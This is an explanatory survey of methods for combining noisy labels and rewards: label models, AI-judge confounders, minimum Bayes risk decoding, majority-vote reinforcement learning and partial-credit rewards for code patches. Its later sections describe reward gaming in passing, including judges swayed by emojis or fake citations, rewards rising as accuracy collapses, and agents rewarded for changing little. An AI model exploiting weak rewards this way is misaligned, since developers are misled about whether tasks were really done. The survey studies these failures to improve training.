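The guarantees that Shin and colleagues prove for rankings assume that the true label can take only two values. Vishwakarma and colleagues allow more by using tensor decomposition. A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions, and theirs has three. Each entry is the average product of one coordinate from each of three sources. If the sources err independently, the whole table is

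T = Σ w_y μ₁(y) ⊗ μ₂(y) ⊗ μ₃(y)

where the sum covers the possible true labels y, w_y is how common each one is, μⱼ(y) is the average position of source j's labels when y is true, and ⊗ multiplies every combination of coordinates. A two-dimensional table can usually be split into such a sum in many ways, but a three-dimensional one generally has only one solution. A program can therefore recover the average positions and calculate each source's typical distance from the truth. It does this separately for the coordinates that count positively and those that count negatively.

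On curved surfaces, a version of the triplet method works without an embedding. On a sphere, if errors are equally likely in every direction,

E[cos d(λ₁, λ₂)] = E[cos d(λ₁, y)] · E[cos d(λ₂, y)]

For text embeddings scaled to length one, cos d is the cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Suppose the average cosine similarity is 0.54 between the first and second sources, 0.45 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third. By the same arithmetic as before, the first source has an average similarity of 0.9 with the truth.

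### Training on the combined labels

Even a good label model produces some wrong pseudolabels. Vishwakarma and colleagues adjust the loss to correct for these errors. Suppose there are two possible labels and the pseudolabel is wrong 10% of the time. The corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss against the pseudolabel minus 0.125 times the loss against the other label. Under exact matching, where the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, a wrong prediction has a corrected loss of 1.125 when the pseudolabel is right and −0.125 when it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. The average for a correct prediction is 0, so both averages are the same as with true labels.

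With more than two labels, the multipliers come from inverting a table of the probabilities that each true label produces each pseudolabel. In the two-label example, if the pseudolabel were wrong half the time, the table would have no inverse, because the pseudolabels would contain no information.

The guarantee applies to the least-squares predictors described earlier. When they are trained on n pseudolabels, their expected squared distance from the truth approaches the best possible at the rate n^(−1/4), the same rate as with true labels. For finite metric spaces, Vishwakarma and colleagues' bound has an extra error term of order √k/d, where k is the number of labels that can be true and d is the number of coordinates. This term comes from the tensor method and doesn't shrink with more data. It doesn't arise for labels on suitable curved surfaces.

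The assumptions behind the result for finite spaces are demanding:

- Every source belongs to some group of three that err independently.
- A source's average label points in roughly the same direction as the truth, which is the counterpart of doing better than chance.
- The number of labels that can be true is no larger than the number of coordinates of either kind. The small tree has only one coordinate that counts negatively, so it fails this condition if more than one label can be true.
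- The training objective rises steadily as a prediction moves away from the best one. This fails if two distant answers are equally good.

Vishwakarma and colleagues say that a more complex analysis could relax the conditions on directions and coordinates. The bound also has large constants, and one factor grows as k^(5/2), where k is the number of possible true labels. For 100 labels, that factor is 100,000. The bound is therefore little help for essays or plans, where almost any text could be the best answer.

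Their experiments used only synthetic data. With three sources and two true rankings of four items, their reliability estimates improved as the number of examples grew, while those from the earlier method of Shin and colleagues barely changed.

### Results with film ratings and parsers

Shin and colleagues tested weighting on real sources. They trained a model to rank sets of five films by their average rating on the website TMDb. The good sources were ratings from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and MovieLens, and the bad ones were heuristics based on popularity, revenue and numbers of votes. The table shows the scaled Kendall tau distance between the model's rankings and the true rankings, where lower is better.

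| Training labels | Distance |
|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of the data | 0.2465 |
| True labels, all the data | 0.2282 |
| IMDb alone | 0.2289 |
| Three good sources, plain vote | 0.2273 |
| Three good sources, weighted | 0.2274 |
| Three good and three bad sources, plain vote | 0.2504 |
| Three good and three bad sources, weighted | 0.2437 |

Weighting made no difference when all the sources were good. When the researchers added bad sources, weighting undid less than a third of the damage. Using IMDb alone would have been better than combining all six sources, so finding and removing bad sources can matter more than weighting them.

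The gain was larger when the task was to predict the ratings themselves. A plain average of the three good sources had a squared error of 0.2754, slightly worse than the 0.2690 from MovieLens alone. The weighted average had an error of 0.2451, close to the 0.2399 from training on true labels for half the data.

Shin and colleagues also combined the outputs of three parsers, programs that mark which word each word in a sentence depends on. They measured the share of words attached correctly on four treebanks, collections of sentences with known parses. The combined parse beat the best single parser on three treebanks, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. On the fourth, it scored 86.6%, below the best single parser's 86.9%.

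### Modelling the distances between annotations

Braylan and colleagues reached a similar idea through research on crowdsourcing. They calculate the distances between annotators' labels for each item and model only those distances. Their main model, multidimensional annotation scaling (MAS), places each label for an item at a point in a three-dimensional space, with the unknown truth at the origin. It fits the positions to the observed distances, while a prior pulls the labels towards the origin. The pull is stronger for annotators whose labels are usually close to others' and for items that seem easy. MAS then returns the submitted label nearest the origin.

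The table compares MAS with a method that ignores reliability and picks the label with the smallest average distance to the others. It also includes a version of MAS that measures each annotator's reliability on the 10% of items with known answers. The last column shows the score from always picking the best submitted label, which requires knowing the truth. Higher scores are better.

| Task | One random label | Smallest average distance | MAS | MAS with known answers | Best submitted label |
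|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, set 1 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.246 | 0.292 | 0.493 |
| Translation, set 2 | 0.178 | 0.238 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.367 |
| Translation, set 3 | 0.166 | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.266 | 0.355 |
| Marking phrases in medical abstracts | 0.567 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.818 |
| Marking names in news articles | 0.609 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.821 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 0.570 | 0.660 | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.743 |

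Most of the improvement came from collecting several labels and choosing a central one. Modelling reliability usually added a little more, but it made results worse on the first translation set. Known answers helped most on translations. But the best submitted translations still scored far higher than the ones any method chose.

When an item has many parts to label, such as all the names in an article, combining labels from different annotators can help. Braylan and colleagues grouped the labels that seemed to refer to the same object and picked the best one in each group. This raised the score for names to 0.789 and for boxes to 0.686.

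They also ran 288 simulations to test when weighting helps. With fewer than five annotators per item, there is often too little data to estimate reliability. For ranked lists from annotators of widely varying skill, weighting lowered the correlation with the true ranking from 0.935 to 0.922 with fewer than five annotators, but raised it from 0.960 to 0.968 with five or more. Weighting also did poorly when most annotators were bad. In an earlier simulation of sentence parsing, MAS rated the worst annotators as the most reliable, and adding known answers corrected the order.

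### When not to combine labels

Braylan and colleagues list shared biases, a wide range of valid answers, and ambiguous instructions as reasons not to combine labels. MAS and the other label models above assume that each item has a single best answer, so they can treat a difference in taste as unreliability.

Suppose ten annotators answer the same questions. Seven always write short answers and three always write long ones, and readers value both. If the distance between two answers is 0 when they are the same length and 1 otherwise, a short answer's average distance to the other nine is 3/9, while a long answer's is 7/9. A label model would estimate that the three long-answer annotators make more than twice as much error as the others and reduce their weight, giving them even less influence than in a plain vote. Scoring annotators against known answers would make this worse if the answer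 key contained only short answers.

A developer can check for this problem before combining the labels. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) compares the distances between labels for the same item with those between labels for different items. If the two sets of distances are similar, the labels agree little more than they would by chance, although a poorly chosen distance metric can also hide real agreement.

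Even annotators who agree closely can be wrong, since those with similar backgrounds may all misread the instructions in the same way. Braylan, Alonso and Lease recommend checking a sample of the agreed labels against what the developer wanted. If the labels fall into distinct groups that all pass this check, keeping one label from each group is safer than combining the groups.

### AI judges that share biases

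Shared mistakes are a particular problem for AI judges, because many were trained on similar data. If each judge's errors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5 with every other judge's, the average of 20 judges is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. Repeated samples from one model share even more of their errors.

Shared mistakes also distort the triplet method's estimates. If the second and third of the three sources (with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5) both favour long answers, they agree more often, and their average product might rise from 0.30 to 0.50. The formula would then estimate accuracies of 0.70, 0.77 and 0.65, so the second source would appear more accurate than the first because of the bias it shares with the third.

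*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents a label model that separates quality from confounders, which are other hidden factors, such as length, that affect several judges. The model has one version for continuous scores and another for discrete judgments.

The version for continuous scores starts with the covariance of the judges' scores, which records how they vary together. It splits the inverse of this table into two parts:

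Θ = S − L

S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and captures direct links between particular judges. L captures a few hidden factors that each affect many judges. Each main direction in L shows how strongly one factor affects each judge. CARE treats the strongest direction as representing quality and weights the judges accordingly.

The weakest step is choosing which factor represents quality, because CARE will select length if it influences the judges more than quality does. When this seems likely, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly. The factors must also affect the judges in different patterns. If every judge responded to quality and length in the same proportion, their scores could not be used to separate the two.

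The version for discrete judgments uses S to sort the judges into three groups that err independently of one another, given answer quality and the confounder. It then applies tensor decomposition, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do, but with four hidden states, since an answer can be good or bad and the confounder can be present or absent.

Zhao and colleagues combined 11 to 20 small language models on 12 datasets. The table shows the average absolute difference from human scores on the six datasets with continuous scores, where lower is better.

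| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | Shin and colleagues' method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 31.15 | 33.66 | 33.93 | 27.63 |
| FeedbackQA | 0.822 | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.730 |
| Review-5K | 2.608 | 2.274 | 2.602 | 1.957 |
| Summarize | 1.417 | 1.394 | 1.362 | 1.325 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.851 | 0.686 | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Yelp | 0.923 | 1.037 | 0.987 | 0.694 |

CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets, and its gain over the plain average ranged from 5% to 33%. The largest gain that Zhao and colleagues highlight, 26.8%, is over majority vote on UltraFeedback. Majority vote is a weak baseline there, and CARE's gain over the plain average was 9%. The method of Shin and colleagues, which doesn't model confounders, beat the plain average on only three datasets.

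On all six of the other datasets, which involved classifications or preferences, the discrete version of CARE was more accurate than the plain average. The continuous version was less accurate than the plain average on three of them, so a developer has to choose the right version. Older label models sometimes failed badly. On one preference dataset, PKU-BETTER, majority vote was right 70.1% of the time, while Dawid–Skene, a label model from 1979, was right only 55.1% of the time. This may be because shared biases make biased judges look reliable.

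The evidence that CARE's confounders correspond to length is mixed. On Review-5K, a set of reviews of research papers, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with length. On PKU-SAFER, the strongest correlation with any feature was only 0.12, again for length. Length is also not always a bias, because some readers want more detail. For them, removing the influence of length would remove part of what they value.

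Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on answers with superficial changes. Adding emojis and formatting shifted CARE's combined score by 0.375 points on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.506 for the plain average. Adding a fake citation shifted it by 0.233 points, compared with 0.325. CARE therefore removed only about a quarter of the effect that these changes had on the plain average.

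In another test, each answer was only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase. Majority vote accepted the word "Solution" as correct 56% of the time, compared with 37% for CARE. Majority vote accepted a lone semicolon 44% of the time, and CARE never did. But every answer in this test was wrong, so a system that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

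## Using agreement among a model's own answers

Label models combine labels from different sources. A developer with only one model can instead sample several answers to the same prompt and see which one the others most resemble. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this by returning the answer with the smallest average distance to the samples:

ŷ = the z with the smallest (1/N) Σ d(z, yᵢ)

Here y₁, …, y_N are the sampled answers and d is the metric. The result is a Fréchet median, computed from the model's samples instead of annotators' labels. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) traces the method to Goel and Byrne, who proposed it for speech recognition in 2000.

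### Selecting one of the samples

Most programs choose only from the samples, so they return the equivalent of the best submitted label. Suppose a model answers the question "Which planets have rings?" five times. Answers A and B name only Saturn. C names Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, which is correct. D names those four plus Mars, and E names those four plus Venus. The distance between two answers is the number of planets that appear in one but not the other.

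| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

C has the smallest total, so the program returns C, the correct answer. Exact matching turns the method into majority voting, as it does with annotators' labels. A and B then have totals of 3 and the others 4, so the program returns "Saturn".

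When the samples contain chains of reasoning, a program can ignore the reasoning and choose the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it self-consistency. It can improve accuracy in mathematics considerably. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 52.8% of the problems in MATH500 correctly with one sample and 71.9% with the most common answer from 256 samples.

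With enough samples, the most frequent answer is also the model's most probable one. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) notes that probability does not reliably match what people prefer, which is one reason to use a graded distance instead. However, *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that common translation measures give different scores when the two texts are swapped, so the selected answer can depend on the direction of comparison.

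### Constructing a new answer

Now suppose the model gives three lists of ringed planets: Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus; Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune; and Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Each list omits a different ringed planet, so selecting any one of them gives an incomplete answer. But every ringed planet appears in at least two of the three lists, so a vote on each planet separately gives the complete answer.

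In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) apply this idea to several kinds of output. They convert each response into a simpler form that suits the task, called a latent structure, and then calculate the best combined answer in that form. For a set of items, that answer contains every item found in at least half of the samples. For a summary, a program extracts a graph of facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the combined answer contains every fact found in at least half of the samples. For embeddings of length one, the best answer under cosine distance is the average embedding, rescaled to length one. For lists of probabilities, it is the ordinary average.

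Constructing these answers also takes less computation than selecting a sample, which requires comparing every pair of samples. These averages and votes need only one pass through the samples.

The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B with 20 samples per question. Lower is better throughout.

| Task | Latent structure | Measure | Best sample | Constructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several answers | Set | Wrong or missing items | 0.838 | 0.729 |
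| Summaries | Graph of facts | Wrong or missing facts | 1.930 | 1.603 |
| Translation | Embedding | Cosine distance | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| Questions with known answer probabilities | List of probabilities | Kullback-Leibler divergence | 10.51 | 7.94 |

The constructed answers also had the smallest distances for the three other models Tomov and colleagues tested. The gains were largest when a model's samples varied most. The method did no better than ordinary decoding on questions with a single short answer, where it is just majority voting.

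The method minimises these distances, and it does less well on other measures. For every model, at least one ordinary decoding method beat the constructed summaries on the F1 score, which balances wrong facts against missing ones. One likely reason is that the majority rule drops any fact that fewer than half the samples mention. For translation, an average embedding isn't a text, so the researchers returned the sampled translation closest to it. These translations scored about the same as ordinary decoding on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality.

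The majority rule can also produce an empty answer. In one of their examples, a model is asked "Which oceans border the USA?" and answers "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian" in three samples. No ocean has a majority, so the constructed answer is the empty set. They regard this as a useful way for a model to abstain when it is uncertain. But two of the three answers are correct, and the rule discards them because each appears in only one sample.

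### Open-ended answers

Two working programs or two good summaries rarely match word for word, so Ontalvilla and colleagues look for agreement among the samples' embeddings. They group the samples into clusters by cosine distance, take the largest cluster and return the sample nearest its centre. The table compares this method with picking a sample at random. The scores are the percentage of correct answers for code and maths, and word overlap with a reference for summaries.

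| Task | Model | Random sample | Sample from largest cluster of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| Code (HumanEval) | Qwen 3 8B | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| Maths (MATH500) | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| Maths (MATH500) | Qwen 3 8B | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| Summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Qwen 3 8B | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Picking the sample farthest from the overall centre cut Llama's maths accuracy sharply, to 30.0%. Llama did equally well with clustering and with picking the sample nearest the overall centre, but Qwen did 4.5 percentage points better with clustering.

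Exact matching works better than embeddings when answers can be matched exactly. On Llama's maths answers, majority voting by exact match gave 71.9%, compared with 69.2% for clustering embeddings of the final answers and 63.9% for clustering embeddings of whole responses. Embeddings of whole responses reflect wording and layout, which don't affect whether the final answer is right.

Long documents have a similar problem, because two good translations may split or reorder sentences differently. *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (Jinnai, 2025) matches the sentences of two documents so that the total difference between matched sentences is as small as possible, and one sentence can match parts of several. With 32 samples, the best version raised a translation score from 68.8 to 75.3 for English to Japanese and from 82.0 to 83.8 for English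 to German. But that score used the same kind of sentence matching and a larger model from the same family as the one used for selection. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap, the method did no better than ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding.

### How close the chosen answer is to the best one

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compare the selected answer with the one that would be most similar, on average, to answers written by people. They measure similarity between 0 and 1 and assume that it is the inner product of two embeddings, each with k coordinates, where k is at least 4. With n samples, the shortfall in average similarity is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

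3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(k log k) + 2W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's. It is the smallest average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The first term halves when the number of samples quadruples, and the second shrinks faster. But with 768 coordinates, a common size, and 256 samples, the second term is about 10, while the shortfall can't exceed 1. The bound therefore describes how the error shrinks but guarantees nothing at the sample sizes in these experiments.

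The third term, 2W, doesn't depend on the number of samples. If a model's answers are typically too short, the most central one will be too short as well, however many the developer samples. More samples don't remove the effect of errors in the similarity measure either.

### When the most typical answer is wrong

Agreement measures how typical an answer is of the model, which is useful only if the model's typical answers are good. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model's samples are independent. If each sample is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time with 25 samples and 98% with 101. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote less reliable, and its accuracy falls from about 15% with 25 samples to 2% with 101.

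Different models may make different mistakes, though judges trained on similar data often share errors. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting varied answers, using different models and sampling the same model repeatedly. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B to estimate people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from 100 photographs per task. For the two weight tasks, they also sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is.

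The median of one answer from each of three models, at temperature 0, beat 68% of the individual guesses on average. Part of this advantage is guaranteed, because the median of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. Adding samples at higher temperatures gave no significant improvement, while combining the three models gave the lowest average error across tasks. A single model was sometimes better on a particular task, but no model was best on all of them. The median also beat the mean, because some guesses were wildly wrong.

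Repeated sampling of one model helped much more on MATH500, probably because errors in a long calculation vary between attempts, while a model that underestimates weights from photographs does so nearly every time. A higher temperature spreads the guesses out but doesn't necessarily move their centre closer to the truth.

Agreement also fails when the best answer is unusual. If a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts and usually makes the same mistake in the rest, 256 samples have a 99.4% chance of including a correct solution, but a vote will almost certainly reject it. A program that can check solutions would find it. For a request such as "Write a metaphor about time", the most central response is likely to be close to what the model writes most often, which may be a cliché.

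### Adding a reward model

A reward model can supply information that agreement alone lacks. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, weight each sample by its reward before comparing them:

ŷ = the z with the largest Σ wᵢ M(z, yᵢ), with wᵢ ∝ exp(R(yᵢ)/β)

M is the similarity between two answers, R is the reward model's score and β controls how much the reward matters. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal, so the method becomes ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding. A very small β puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring sample, so the method returns that sample. At β = 0.1, the paper's usual setting, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a sample's weight by about 2.7, so two samples that score 0.7 can outweigh three that score 0.6.

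On MATH-500, the method usually matched or beat the better of two simpler methods: picking the highest-scoring sample, and weighting votes in proportion to reward. On code, it performed similarly to picking the highest-scoring sample, the best existing method tested, and did better with the smaller model and with larger numbers of samples. Another version keeps sampling until it has enough high-scoring answers. With the stronger of two Qwen models, this version stopped after one sample on all but the hardest 15% of maths problems.

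### Training on the consensus

Sampling many answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so developers can train a model to produce the consensus answer directly. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) pairs the most central sample with the least central and trains the model to prefer the first. *Semantic Voting* (2025) uses each response's average similarity to the others as a pseudolabel for open-ended tasks. Training on these pseudolabels matched or beat training on the model's evaluations of its own responses, and the pseudolabels took as little as 0.1% to 5% as much computation to produce.

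Reinforcement learning can use the majority vote as a reward, giving 1 to samples whose final answer matches the majority and 0 to the rest. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what this does. If p is the majority answer's current probability and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the current policy, the best policy for one round gives that answer the probability

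p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the majority answer's probability would rise from 40% to 64% after one round and 83% after two. Real updates move it only part of the way toward these values. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update raises its probability, training ends with all the probability on that answer.

If training did only this, it could improve accuracy no more than a vote already can. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would go from answering 52.8% of MATH500 attempts correctly to about 71.9%, and it would always be right on some problems and always wrong on the others.

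In experiments by He and colleagues with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, training on the majority vote at first matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition maths benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with the majority vote. This changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct on only three of the problems.

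*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to avoid false majorities by sampling in two stages and rewarding answers according to the harmonic mean of their support in each, so an answer popular in only one stage gets a low reward. But both stages rely on the same model, so a mistake common in both can still get a high reward.

Collapse depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues' runs were stable with 128 problems or fewer and went wrong with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model in which every problem has two possible answers, + and −:

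change in zᵢ = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all problems)

Here N is the number of problems, zᵢ is the log-odds that the model answers + on problem i, η is the learning rate, and λ is how strongly shared parameters affect every answer. F is the average push towards the current majority. With three samples per problem, F is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +.

The first term makes the model more confident on each problem separately, and it weakens as N grows. The second pushes the model towards the same answer on every problem, and it doesn't weaken. At first the pushes towards + and − may cancel out, but sampling noise soon makes one slightly stronger. As long as the majority answers have probabilities below about 79%, this bias grows. With more problems, the model takes longer to become confident on each one, so the bias has more time to grow. Eventually the model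 gives the same answer to every problem, and the majority-vote reward is perfect.

In Ding's experiments with a small Transformer, removing the parameters' shared effect prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Rewarding the model for using both answers equally often across a batch stopped it from giving the same answer to every input. But the model then collapsed in a different way, also unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell.

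## Partial credit for code and reasoning steps

Developers can often check a program or a chain of reasoning against an external standard, such as tests, a human-written fix or a known final answer. The simplest reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard for the model to exploit but, as with an exact-match reward, the model learns nothing from it when every attempt fails.

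In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every response gets a reward of 0, every advantage is also 0 and the group has no effect. Partial credit gives failed attempts different rewards, which helps only if the higher-scoring ones are closer to working.

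### Three ways to score a patch

A patch is a set of changes to existing code. Suppose a function that checks whether someone may vote contains the line `return age >= 21`, and the voting age has changed to 18. The developers' own fix, which serves as the reference, is `return age >= 18`. A model proposes two patches:

- Patch A is `return age > 18`. It is one character short of the reference, and it wrongly turns away 18-year-olds.
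- Patch B replaces the line with three lines: `if age < 18:`, then an indented `return False`, then `return True`. It is correct.

Ten tests call the function with the ages 5, 10, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 30, 50 and 80.

| Measure | Patch A (wrong) | Patch B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 0 | 0 |
| Text similarity to the reference | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Similarity in meaning, judged by a model | 0.2 | 0.9 |
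| Share of tests passed | 0.9 | 1 |
| All tests passed | 0 | 1 |

Python's difflib library calculates the text similarity, here using only the new code. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts, which gives 30/31 for patch A and 20/57 for patch B. This measure ranks the two patches in the wrong order. The judge's scores are invented, and a real judge might overlook the missing equals sign. The share of tests passed ranks the patches correctly, but only because one test uses the age 18. Without that test, both patches would score 1.

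### Similarity to a reference patch

Running the tests of real software projects takes a lot of computing resources, and many projects have no environment ready to run them in. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) therefore used text similarity as the reward in *SWE-RL*. They selected high-quality bug fixes from about 11 million code changes that developers had merged on GitHub. A response in the wrong format got −1, and any other response got a score from 0 to 1 for the similarity between its patch and the developers' patch, measured with difflib.

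Llama-3.3-70B trained this way solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked GitHub issues. It wrote 500 patches per issue and used tests to help choose one. When given the right files and a single attempt, it fixed 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations and 5.4% for the original Llama. Much of the gain over the original came from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original's answers were in the right format. The fine-tuned model formatted its answers slightly more reliably than the reinforcement learning model, so formatting can't explain the five-point gap between them.

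Wei and colleagues also trained a version with an exact-match reward. It learned the format about equally well but fixed fewer bugs. Its average reward was still roughly zero at the end of training because real patches vary too much to match exactly. The comparison shows that text similarity is better than a reward that almost never changes, but not that text similarity tracks correctness. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding similarity may discourage the model from exploring fixes that work but look different, like patch B.

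### Asking a model to compare patches

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a 72-billion-parameter coding model whether the generated patch and the reference patch were similar in meaning, and used the probability of "YES" as the reward. Patches that couldn't be parsed got −1, and those that left the code unchanged got 0. To compare this reward with text similarity, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each reward. They also tried replacing every similarity score below 0.5 with 0. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues solved.

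| Reward | Right files given, average | Right files given, best of four | Files found automatically, average | Files found automatically, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Text similarity, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Judged similarity | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Judged similarity, cut-off at 0.5 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

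The cut-off improved all four results for text similarity and worsened three of the four for judged similarity. Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity is unreliable below 0.5, while a judge's low scores are still useful. This seems plausible, but the differences are small, and a gap of 0.2 points is only one issue out of 500. The cut-off also doesn't fix the underlying problem, because patch B's score would fall from 0.35 to 0 and patch A would keep its 0.97.

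A judge can also score an attempt without any reference patch. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two such judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. When they were used as rewards, training improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other. The successful judge was better at separating working attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were three times better calibrated (a calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the attempt works). Picking the best attempt only requires getting the top of the ranking right, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. Training with the final model raised the share of issues solved by three percentage points over training on test results.

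Developers have since moved mostly to scoring code by running it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, whose only reward is verified completion of the task, and Qwen3-Coder, which trained by running code in 20,000 parallel environments. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a mix of methods for the successor to Nemotron-Cascade. Its developers rewarded competition programs only for complete success, "to avoid potential reward hacking". They kept a judge for repairs, because most repairs had no environment to run in, and ignored any bug for which no attempt scored above 0.5, because such bugs destabilised training. They then trained the model as an agent, with rewards from compiling the code and running the tests.

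### Counting the tests passed

The share of tests passed is an appealing form of partial credit because it measures what the code does. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an all-or-nothing reward on programming problems, keeping everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

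| Model | All-or-nothing, one attempt | Share of tests, one attempt | All-or-nothing, any of 16 attempts | Share of tests, any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early training for the first model, but it didn't raise final performance, and with 16 attempts it was worse for all three models. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing credit a third of the way through training.

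Among groups whose attempts differed in score, 47% of attempts scored between 0 and 1, but these scores did not reliably rank attempts by how close they were to a correct solution. One problem is to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A brute-force solution multiplies all the numbers together and divides the enormous product by each one in turn. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time, but no small fix would make it fast enough. Another attempt scored lower despite using the right method, because one logical error made it fail every test.

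Li and colleagues had a strong model sort failed attempts at 392 problems, none of which had been fully solved, into those that needed a small fix and those that took the wrong approach. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems. On 116 of these, the best-scoring attempt with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable attempt. On 225 of the 392, training would have made some attempt with a wrong approach more likely and some fixable attempt less likely. These effects largely cancelled out, and a training step barely changed the probability of a known correct solution.

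A further problem in real projects is that most tests already pass before the agent changes anything. In the voting example, the old code passes seven of the ten tests, so an agent that does nothing scores 0.7. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages. Training therefore favoured agents that changed little, and performance soon collapsed.

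CodeLift recalculates the weight of each test at every training step. It puts tests in the same group if exactly the same patches pass them, so a hundred tests of one feature can count as one. It also groups patches that pass the same tests. It then weights each group of tests in proportion to the share of patch groups that fail it.

| Tests | Old code | Patch A | Patch B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
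| Age 18 | fail | fail | pass | 2/3 |
| Ages 19 and 20 | fail | pass | pass | 1/3 |
| The other seven ages | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

The three now score 0, 1/3 and 1, instead of 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Doing nothing no longer earns credit, and patch A loses much more for its mistake.

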